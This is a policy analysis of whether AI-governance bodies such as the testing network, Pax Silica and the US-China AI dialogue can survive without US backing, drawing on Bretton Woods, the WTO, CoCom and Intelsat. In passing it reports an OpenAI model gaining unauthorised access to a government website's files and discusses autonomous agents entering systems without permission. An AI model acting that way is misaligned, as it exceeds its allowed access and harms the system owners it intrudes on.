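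The network's work of testing AI models is technical, which ought to improve its chances of survival. But technical organisations seem to last partly because governments seldom fight over their subject, and governments may well fight over a test that finds a leading company's model dangerous. The network also has few members and is still at the age when formal organisations are most likely to die. If the United States left, the network would lose a founder and its most powerful member. Pax Silica is closer to the economic and security organisations, which have a worse survival record than technical ones.

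WAICO shares some of these weaknesses. It is new, and its council can decide by majority vote. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with majority voting were more likely to die in their first ten years or so than those that always required consensus, but less likely to die later. They suggest that voting coalitions need time to settle.

Of the 561 formal organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 47, or about 8%, died within their first ten years. The data cover at least the first ten years of every organisation. The count includes mergers and successions, but may miss a few young organisations that had become inactive too recently to be classed as dead. This rough base rate would be a reasonable starting point for estimating WAICO's chance of formally ending within ten years of taking effect. The chance that it becomes hollow is probably higher, given how many of Gray's economic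 organisations did.

The studies don't support a base rate for the testing network or Pax Silica. A rate of 8% would probably be too optimistic, because a body without a treaty or much staff can stop working without any government having to admit it has ended.

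## What happened to earlier US-led institutions?

Four American-led arrangements show what happens inside an institution when its leader weakens or loses interest, in more detail than statistics on how often organisations shut down. The fixed exchange rates agreed at Bretton Woods ended, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) still operates. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has lost its court of appeal, and some of its members have built a substitute. The export-control group CoCom gave way to a looser one, and the satellite consortium Intelsat became a private company. Because these cases are a selection of very different outcomes, they can't show how often each outcome occurs, but they can show which parts of an institution lasted and whether American weakness caused the other parts to fail.

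### Bretton Woods and the IMF

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a postwar monetary system. They agreed that each member of the new International Monetary Fund (IMF) would set a value for its currency in gold or dollars and keep the market rate within 1% of it. A member would need the Fund's consent to make a large change to that value. The Fund could lend foreign currency to a member that was running short, to give it time to adjust.

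The United States anchored the system by promising foreign governments an ounce of gold for every $35 they presented. After the war it held enough gold to make this promise believable, so other countries could treat dollars as almost equivalent to gold.

The economist Robert Triffin explained around 1960 why this was unlikely to last. As trade grew, other countries wanted larger reserves of dollars, which they could get only if the United States paid out more than it took in. But the more dollars they held, the harder it was for American gold to cover them. If the United States has gold worth 20 and foreign governments hold dollars worth 10, none of them has reason to worry. If the gold falls to 10 and the dollars rise to 40, the gold covers only a quarter of the claims, so each government has a reason to ask for its gold before the others do.

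From 1961 the United States and seven European countries shared the burden of holding the gold price near $35 an ounce. Their London Gold Pool sold gold whenever the market price threatened to rise much higher. The United States provided half of the gold, West Germany 11%, Britain, France and Italy 9% each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland 4% each. This arrangement was close to the k-group that Snidal later described, and it worked for several years. France stopped contributing in 1967, and the United States took over its share. After Britain devalued the pound that November, speculators tried to buy more gold than the members were willing to sell, and the members closed the pool in March 1968.

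West Germany also helped by not asking for gold. In 1967 the president of its central bank assured Washington in writing that the bank would keep its dollars. West Germany relied on American troops for its defence, and the two governments had been arguing about who should pay for them. France, which relied less on the United States, exchanged large amounts of dollars for gold.

On 15 August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10% surcharge on many imports. The main trading countries agreed on new fixed rates that December, but by March 1973 the major currencies were floating. An amendment to the IMF's rules made floating legal in 1978. Members may now choose almost any exchange-rate arrangement, as long as they don't manipulate their rates to gain an unfair advantage.

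American decline was part of the cause, since the United States had a smaller share of the world's gold and exports than before. But Washington could have defended the dollar for longer by raising interest rates and cutting spending, though this would have increased unemployment before the 1972 election. The United States also still had a good deal of power, since its surcharge helped push other countries into accepting a cheaper dollar.

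In 1972, European governments that still wanted stable exchange rates began to keep their currencies within narrow bands of one another. This led to the European Monetary System in 1979 and eventually to the euro. The West German mark became the anchor, so the old rule of stable exchange rates survived within Europe under West German rather than US leadership.

The IMF lost its main rule but kept its staff, its money and its lending experience. In the mid-1970s it lent to countries hurt by high oil prices, and in 1976 it lent to Britain. After Mexico announced in 1982 that it couldn't pay its foreign debts, the IMF was central to managing the debt crises of developing countries. It now has 191 members.

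However, the IMF has never had to work without American consent. Its most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, which is enough to block them. In the 1970s, when the American share was about to fall below 20%, members agreed to raise the threshold from 80% to 85%. The Fund's history is therefore good evidence that an organisation can outlive its original purpose, but weak evidence that it can outlive American support.

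### The WTO's missing judges

When WTO members have a dispute, a panel decides whether a government has broken the trade rules, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body. The panel's ruling becomes binding unless one side appeals or all the members agree to reject it. The Appellate Body has seats for seven judges and needs three for each case. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment.

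Other countries could easily have provided the judges and the money, but the United States' willingness to obey the rulings was harder to replace. That willingness was valuable to everyone who sold goods in the United States, the world's largest import market.

American officials had complained for years that the Appellate Body's judges were inventing obligations. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked all new appointments. The Appellate Body ceased to function on 11 December 2019, as Zhou reported in *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*. The Biden administration kept up the block, as has the second Trump administration. In this case, a strong state withdrew its support. The consensus rule would have let a small country block appointments too, but a small country would probably have given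 in to the others long ago.

A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that can't hear it, which keeps the ruling from becoming final. Trade officials call this appealing "into the void". Indonesia did it in 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States has done it too.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Washington says the Appellate Body departed from the WTO agreements in 56 instances between 2000 and 2019. It opposes the body resuming work while members discuss reform.

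Those discussions have achieved little. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records that members missed their own end-of-2024 deadline for reforming dispute settlement, and that nobody had reported any progress since. This autumn, members were holding information sessions, including one on making panel rulings final. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years.

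### A court of appeal for the willing

Some WTO members set up a way to hear appeals among themselves without the United States. The WTO's rules already allowed governments to settle disputes by arbitration, and in 2020 a group of members agreed to use that procedure for appeals under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Because they relied on an existing rule, they didn't need to amend a treaty or ask for American consent. Each appeal goes to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, and their decision is binding. The MPIA took effect less than five months after the Appellate Body stopped functioning.

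The MPIA has grown from 19 members to 35 in about six years, counting the European Union as one member. Zhou counts the 19 founders this way. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports that the MPIA now has 62 members, which together account for 60.4% of world trade. That total also includes the EU's 27 member states, and leaving them out gives the figure of 35.

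Japan and Britain were outside the arrangement at first but have since joined. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists both among the participants in March 2026, along with China, Brazil, Canada and Australia. The United States and India are not on the list.

The MPIA protects less trade than its participants' 60.4% share of world trade suggests, because it applies only when both sides in a dispute have joined. If every country traded with others in proportion to their shares of world trade, about 36% of world trade would be between two participants (0.604 × 0.604). Brazil has joined, but that doesn't help it in its present case against American tariffs. The United States hasn't joined, so it could still block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

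The MPIA has had little direct use. By late March 2026 it had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO press release. One was about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, and the other about Chinese court orders in patent disputes. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, said that the number of appeals was the wrong measure, because the participants had also promised not to appeal into the void. This is reasonable, since a government that knows an appeal will be heard may accept the panel's ruling or settle. But there may also be few appeals because the members have few serious disputes with one another.

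Okonjo-Iweala has gone further and called it a "myth" that the WTO's dispute settlement system isn't functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members have brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began. That is about eight a year. The WTO numbers its disputes in order, and Brazil's recent complaint is number 646, so members must have brought roughly 590 cases between 1995 and 2019, or about 24 a year. The missing judges can't explain the whole fall, because members were already bringing fewer cases before the paralysis than in the 1990s, but the system now does much less than it did.

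The WTO also shows that governments find it much easier to support an institution in words than to accept its constraints. Even if all 62 MPIA members are among the 132 governments that keep asking for new judges, at least 70 say they want a working court of appeal but haven't joined the one available, where they could lose cases as well as win them.

### CoCom and its weaker successor

CoCom began limiting exports of military technology to communist countries at the end of the 1940s. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members agreed on lists of goods, and any member could veto another's export of a listed item. *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (Grimmett 2006) explains that CoCom had no treaty and that the United States was the member most likely to use the veto.

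The United States supplied much of the technology on the lists and applied most of the pressure to keep them strict. Under a 1951 law, it threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped banned goods to the Soviet bloc. The threat lost its force once European countries no longer needed the aid. Grimmett notes that France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more interested in making exports easier.

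The allies refused to follow the United States when they thought the costs were too high. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The British, French, West German and Italian governments backed the companies, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. As in the present dispute over servicing ASML's machines in China, allies that accepted controls in principle resisted an American attempt to extend them unilaterally.

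Individual companies also broke the rules. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, and disguised the sales in their export papers. The case became public only in 1987, so even a group made up mostly of military allies could take years to detect a violation.

CoCom ended when American power was at or near its peak. The Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991, and the West now wanted to trade with its successor states and assist them. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it and did so on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists as a basis for national controls until a successor was ready. The new controls began on 1 November 1996, two years and seven months after CoCom closed.

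The Wassenaar Arrangement had 33 founding members, including Russia and several other former targets of CoCom's export controls. The United States wanted each government to notify the others before a sensitive export, but no other government did. Under the final rules, governments decide for themselves what to export and report certain sales and refusals afterwards. A member may sell something that another has refused to sell to the same customer, as long as it tells the others within 60 days. In 1999 the United States proposed banning this practice, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked the proposal.

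In CoCom, the United States could have stopped France from selling a machine tool by objecting to the sale. In Wassenaar, it can refuse to sell the tool itself, but a French company may still take the order, and the United States may learn about the sale two months later.

The shared lists survived and still save each country from drawing up its own, but adding items to them requires consensus. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Commission in 2024 cited reports that Russia had blocked new controls on emerging technologies. The EU's member states then accepted additional commitments outside the consensus decisions, and in 2025 the EU began listing those items separately. In November 2026 it added more data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment to the separate list. Wassenaar still matters, since most of the EU's other changes come from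 decisions by groups like it, but members that want stricter controls on the most contested technologies now coordinate outside it.

### Intelsat's changing votes

Intelsat was created in 1964 to build a single worldwide system of communications satellites. Several proposals for an international AI organisation copy its structure, in which each country owned a share of the system and voted according to that share.

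The United States supplied most of the money and nearly all of the technology for the satellite system, including the rockets. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, represented the United States and managed the system. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives Comsat 61% of the shares and votes, followed by Britain with 8.4% and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. The members planned to spend $200 million, of which the American share was $122 million.

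The American majority was meant to be safe. New members would take their shares proportionally from the original members, but together they could have at most 17%. They could therefore reduce the American share only to 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%.

Even with a majority, Comsat couldn't make important decisions alone. It needed another 12.5 percentage points from the other members. At the original shares, France and West Germany together had 12.2, which wasn't quite enough. All the European members combined had 30.5, and Australia, Canada and Japan combined had 8.5, so the Europeans could block a decision if they voted together. For some decisions, such as budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could delay these decisions until then, but Comsat could then pass them if Australia, Canada and Japan all supported it.

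The members had agreed to treat these rules as temporary and to negotiate permanent ones, which they hoped to have in effect by 1970. The permanent rules, set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect on 12 February 1973 and reduced American control considerably.

| | 1964 agreement | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|
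| Basis of each member's share | Fixed quotas, reduced as others joined | Use of the satellites |
| Highest American vote | 61% | 40% |
| Extra votes the United States needed for an important decision | 12.5 points out of 39 | 26.7 points out of 60, from at least three other governors |
| Could others decide without it? | No | Yes, if all but three governors agreed |
| Manager | Comsat | A director general responsible to the board |

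The figures for the extra votes assume the United States had its original quota under the first agreement and the maximum vote under the second. The board of governors had about 20 members, each representing a country or a group of countries. If one governor's share was above 40%, the others divided the excess equally. With 20 other governors and an American share of 50%, each would have gained half a percentage point. That would have mattered little to Britain, but it would have raised a governor with 1% of the vote to 1.5%.

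The United States had good reason to accept these terms. A satellite link to France is useless without a French ground station, so Washington needed partners to make its own investment pay. It was also still the largest user and would keep the largest vote. The bargain attracted new members, bringing the total to 109 by 1983. The Soviet Union founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained much smaller.

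European members of Intelsat hedged by developing their own satellites and rockets. France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie in the early 1970s and asked the United States to launch it. Washington agreed only if they didn't use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

Intelsat's monopoly ended partly because the United States stopped supporting it. The 1971 agreement required members to consult Intelsat about separate satellite systems, but its assembly could only make recommendations. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private international systems were in the national interest, and a private American competitor, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988. Fibre-optic cables began carrying calls across the Atlantic the same year. In 2000 Congress passed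 a law pressing Intelsat to privatise, and in July 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a private company. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to ensure that the company kept serving poor and remote countries. The Luxembourg company SES bought Intelsat in 2025.

Intelsat served far more countries after the United States lost its majority than before, and nothing in this history suggests that it needed a dominant state to operate. New technology and a change in American economic policy eventually removed the reason for governments to own the satellites.

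### Which theories do the cases support?

| Case | Main cause of change | What other states did | Outcome | Function that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods | American decline and withdrawal | Shared the cost for a time, then floated their currencies or built regional systems | The exchange-rate rules ended and the IMF continued | Crisis lending and monitoring |
| WTO appeals | American withdrawal | Built an interim substitute | Appeals continue for some members only | Panels for all members, binding appeals for 62 |
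| CoCom | End of the Soviet threat | Agreed to close it and kept the lists | Dissolved and replaced by a looser group | Shared lists and exchange of information |
| Intelsat | New technology and a change in American policy | Gained votes, then agreed to privatise | The organisation's main assets became a private company | Satellite communication |

Bretton Woods gives hegemonic stability theory its best support. The exchange-rate system depended on one country, the United States, keeping an expensive promise to convert dollars into gold, and the Gold Pool suggests that a small group could delay the collapse but not prevent it. The IMF's survival fits Keohane's argument instead. Its members already had an organisation that could assess a country's finances and lend to it, and giving it new work was easier than creating another one.

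The WTO case also supports Keohane, as well as Snidal's argument about small groups. A large share of members preserved binding appeals among themselves with little effort, and quickly, because the rules already existed. But the case also supports Mearsheimer. The United States, the strongest member, stopped the appeals court when it disliked the results, and no arrangement among the other members has made it accept a ruling since.

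Theories that tie an institution's survival to its leader's strength explain CoCom's end poorly. CoCom ended when the United States was unusually powerful and still wanted strict controls. Its members no longer shared a purpose, so they had no reason to accept an American veto. NATO faced the same change and survived, which supports Keohane's point that the distribution of power can't explain why some institutions outlast others.

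Intelsat comes closest to Ikenberry's account of a leader that, while still strong, gives up some control in return for others' participation. But the weaker members had to bargain for this concession, and the need for ground stations abroad gave them unusual leverage.

A fall in American relative power was a major cause only in the Bretton Woods case, and even then the US government had some choice. These cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when the United States loses interest in an institution, or the institution loses its purpose, than of what would happen if the United States became much weaker.

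### How AI differs

In the earlier cases, governments usually controlled what their partners needed. They held the gold, and they decided whether to obey a trade ruling. With AI, private companies have the models and much of the expertise. This could make an institution more durable, since a company might keep working with foreign testers after the American government loses interest. But the administration has shown that it can stop such cooperation, by blocking early access for British testers. Comsat was private too, but it owed its position to Congress and formally represented the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such role and have their own commercial interests, so a foreign government may need to bargain with both Washington and the companies.

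Institutions governing AI would also have much less time to adjust. Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect eight and a half years after its interim one. If sales of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be about 2,400 times larger after the same period. Growth will probably slow well before then, but at that rate sales would grow tenfold even in the 31 months that separated CoCom's closure from the first Wassenaar controls. A list of dangerous AI capabilities or advanced chips could be badly out of date after three years, even though a list of machine tools may still be useful. The MPIA is a more encouraging precedent, because its founders needed only months to adapt an existing procedure.

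The third difference is that the chip supply is concentrated. CoCom needed 17 governments because many countries could make machine tools and electronics. A much smaller group, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, could control most of the advanced chip supply. They could coordinate outside Wassenaar, which needs Russia's consent to act and doesn't include Taiwan.

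Such a small group would be easier to organise but less able to replace a missing member. If one country stops nominating trade judges, another can nominate them. The Gold Pool could carry on for a while without France because the other members had gold too. If the Netherlands left a chip-control group, no other member could take over its control of ASML. If the United States left, the rest would still control important machines and factories, but they would have to enforce their rules against Nvidia and the American cloud companies without help from the government that regulates those companies.

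## How much do today's AI arrangements depend on Washington, and what happened when it pulled back?

AI arrangements vary widely in how much they depend on the United States. British testers can't examine an unreleased American model if Washington persuades its developer to refuse, whereas an AI summit or a UN panel can go ahead despite American objections. The Trump administration has pulled back from several of these arrangements since early 2025, and they have mostly carried on. But the most damaging pullback, which kept British testers away from a new model, lasted only about six weeks, and Washington hasn't pulled back from Pax Silica, which relies heavily on American initiative.

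### The testing network

The testing network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they gave the network its present name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

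The network's new name, which leaves out the word "safety", is only weak evidence that Washington imposed its preferences on the other members. The Trump administration had already dropped the word from the name of its own testing centre, but Britain had done the same several months earlier, in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Britain's new role as coordinator is a small transfer of leadership, since the coordinator mostly arranges meetings and shapes the network's work. The United States remained a member, so Britain hasn't had to run the network without it.

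Much of the network's technical work doesn't need American permission. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, members tested Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta whose weights anyone could download. A later exercise, which compared how well models answered in ten languages, also used models with downloadable weights. A tester in Nairobi can run such a model without asking Meta or Washington, even if relations with the United States get worse.

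Since the renaming, the network has focused on testing methods. In 2026 Britain's institute published an account of good evaluation practice and open questions. This work is useful because small differences in method can produce very different results. If a model has a 40% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 40%, while one that allows two independent attempts will report 64%. Without a common method, governments might mistake this for a difference between models.

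This is a modest function, though. Members haven't promised to test every powerful model, publish what they find or stop a dangerous release. The network has survived a change of coordinator, but it hasn't had to make a government accept a significant sacrifice.

### Britain loses early access

Testing unreleased models, by contrast, requires developers to provide them. Britain's institute gets them through voluntary arrangements with companies, which did not originate with Washington. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the two companies signed non-binding agreements with the American institute in August 2024. By then, Anthropic had already worked with the British institute to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. The American institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies.

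By 2026 the American government was taking more control over who could use the most powerful models. Earlier that year it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. At the start of September, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute, and said that only a set of American organisations could use it.

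The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he also stressed what the institute could still do. For example, it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

An explanation emerged around 25 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British testers their newest models until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

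The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the same reason. This is plausible, because a model that is good at hacking may find flaws in software that American agencies use, and those agencies would want time to fix them before more people could use the model. The request also became public the same week Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

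But security may not have been the only motive. Trump had just dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", while Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was promoting his country's institute as a leader in AI safety. If Washington only wanted to fix American software, access to each model should have returned as soon as its review ended. If it also wanted to control what foreign governments could learn, access would depend more on political relations.

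### How far did the block go?

The sources closest to the American action described it as a request, though some news reports called it a ban. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report, says the companies had to choose between withholding their models from Britain and angering the White House. A company that regularly needs government contracts, licences or goodwill may treat such a request much like an order.

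The date of the request isn't public, so it's hard to be sure that the request caused every refusal. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the request became known, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave the British institute no explanation at the time. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to domestic and foreign partners as soon as possible. That coordination makes government influence likely, even if the company also had its own reasons for caution.

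The number of models affected is also uncertain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model. The other accounts identify only Mythos 5.1. The British testers didn't lose all their access, since they still had access to GPT-6 Astra, although the American government may simply have finished reviewing that model first.

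On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, another Reuters report, carried by The Business Times. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that access had been restored. His announcement came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1 and 16 days after the request became public.

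LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, who credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought ministers and technology executives together. If these accounts are right, access returned at least partly for political reasons, although American agencies may also have finished the repairs they wanted to make.

### Could Britain replace what it lost?

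Britain has the world's best-funded government agency for testing AI, but the agency's money and expertise couldn't get Britain access to a model that Anthropic kept on its own servers. Britain also couldn't quickly switch to an equivalent. Open-weight models were about four months behind, so a comparable one would probably have arrived well after the 40 days ended.

The damage was still limited. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so Britain was less exposed than if the model had been on general sale, and the institute kept working on other models. A six-month block across several companies would have been a much harder test, especially if those companies had released their models to the British public in the meantime.

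In response, Britain stayed close to Washington but talked about depending on it less. LBC reports that Narayan planned to argue for developing more technology at home. Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that helps countries agree on one set of global principles for advanced AI, and intends to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. These plans are a form of hedging, but none would have given the British institute an equivalent of Mythos 5.1 in September.

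Asked how long the new arrangement might last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that his testers would be able to examine the latest generation of models.

The solution was also specific to Britain. Accounts of the reversal credit talks between London, Washington and the companies, and don't mention the testing network that Britain coordinates. Kenya and Singapore belong to the same network, but they have less influence in Washington and smaller testing programmes to offer American companies. If each member has to negotiate its own access, members can share methods as equals and still differ in their access to the most important models.

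### Pax Silica

Washington has treated Pax Silica, its coalition for securing the AI supply chain, very differently. Seven governments signed the first declaration in December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. By June 2026 the coalition had 21 members, including the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

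The number of members isn't the same as the number that signed each text.

| Declaration | Date | Governments that signed | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 12 December 2025 | 7 | Cooperation on AI supply chains and economic security |
| AI Opportunity | 25 June 2026 | 35 | Policies that favour growth, investment and trusted suppliers |
| San Francisco | 15 November 2026 | 10 | A shared account of which technologies and infrastructure to protect |

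All seven original signatories signed again in San Francisco, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The June text was broader and attracted governments outside the main group, while the November text came out of a smaller event for the coalition's founders, so the drop from 35 signatories to ten doesn't mean the coalition was shrinking.

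None of this creates a strong legal obligation. AsiaOne describes the first declaration as non-binding. In the San Francisco text, which Tulsa Today reprints in full, the signatories declare a "common understanding" but agree to no list of banned exports, no inspections and no penalty for breaking a promise. CoCom had no treaty either, but it had shared lists and a veto.

The signatories defined the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. They count a technology as sensitive if hostile actors could gain a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage by acquiring it. This covers knowledge and materials as well as finished goods. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems, communications networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. This shared language could help governments write compatible rules later, but each government still has to decide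 which factories, chips and ports the definitions cover.

The State Department proposed five working groups in its summary of the declaration:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The declaration itself doesn't name these groups. They could eventually turn shared principles into rules, but in November they were only proposals.

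### Secure chips and safe models

A secure supply chain doesn't make AI models safe. Suppose a company buys chips legally, protects them from theft and uses them to train a model that can hack into hospitals' networks. The San Francisco Declaration gives governments a reason to protect the chips and perhaps those networks, but it doesn't require anyone to test the model. The signatories mention the risk of misuse, so the group on security and resilience might take up model testing, but they haven't committed to it.

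American officials have promoted Pax Silica mainly as a way to encourage AI development. At the June summit Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the project, said governments shouldn't see AI primarily "through the lens of restriction". If Pax Silica lasts for decades, that will be good evidence that countries can cooperate on chips, minerals and shipping, but much weaker evidence that they can cooperate to stop the release of a dangerous model.

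The coalition depends on the United States for leadership, access to chips and some of its money. NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* reports that Washington committed $50 million to PaxPass, a system for checking trusted shipments in advance so that they can pass through Panama more quickly. Japan or the EU could easily replace that money, but Nvidia's chips or the American diplomats who organise the coalition would be harder to replace. Helberg promised that Pax Silica would not become "another international bureaucracy". This keeps it cheap, but it may also leave no staff to carry on the work if Washington loses interest.

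However, the United States also needs its partners' chipmaking machines and factories, so it has a reason to keep the coalition going. That reason doesn't apply to British safety tests. The National's list of members doesn't include Taiwan, despite TSMC's importance.

Members can also use Pax Silica to hedge. Kazakhstan is on The National's list and is also listed as a signatory of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. The San Francisco signatories' commitment to reducing "excessive dependencies" could also justify buying less from America, although Washington presumably had China in mind.

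The United States has been expanding Pax Silica, so the coalition's growth doesn't show that it could survive without American support. A better test would be whether the other members continued the work if Washington stopped funding PaxPass or skipped the working groups.

### The dialogue with China

The US-China dialogue depends on Washington in another way. Either country could end it by refusing to take part, and no third country could replace the one that left.

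The US and Chinese governments held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Chinese state radio, reported that they discussed technological risks and global governance, and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The talks planned for September 2026 would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

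The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, shortly before Xi and Trump met in Washington. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying the dialogue operates under the two countries' system for economic and trade consultations.

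After the summit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
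| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

The American text, read strictly, could mean that the next meeting would take place before November. Both governments later indicated that it would be in November, so the difference seems to have had little practical effect.

The US and China disagreed more openly about the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* America's partners have also been careful about the term. According to a footnote to the San Francisco Declaration, some participants take it to mean artificial intelligence.

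The greater weakness is that neither text says how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other.

Experts interviewed by VOA disagree about which AI incidents the United States and China would have to report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects governments to give notice when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital's computers and left without damaging anything, Triolo's rule would require a warning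 and Chan's might not, although the Chinese government would probably want one.

Triolo says that a channel would also require both governments to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and that they would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. The United States took a step in this direction in October, when Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models. Washington would still have to decide how much to tell Beijing, because a detailed report could reveal what an American model can do.

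### Did the November meeting happen?

Preparations for another round were well advanced by mid-November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be more practical than the general risks and benefits in the September texts.

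Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Two days later the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. It isn't yet clear whether that round took place, so the September session is firmer evidence.

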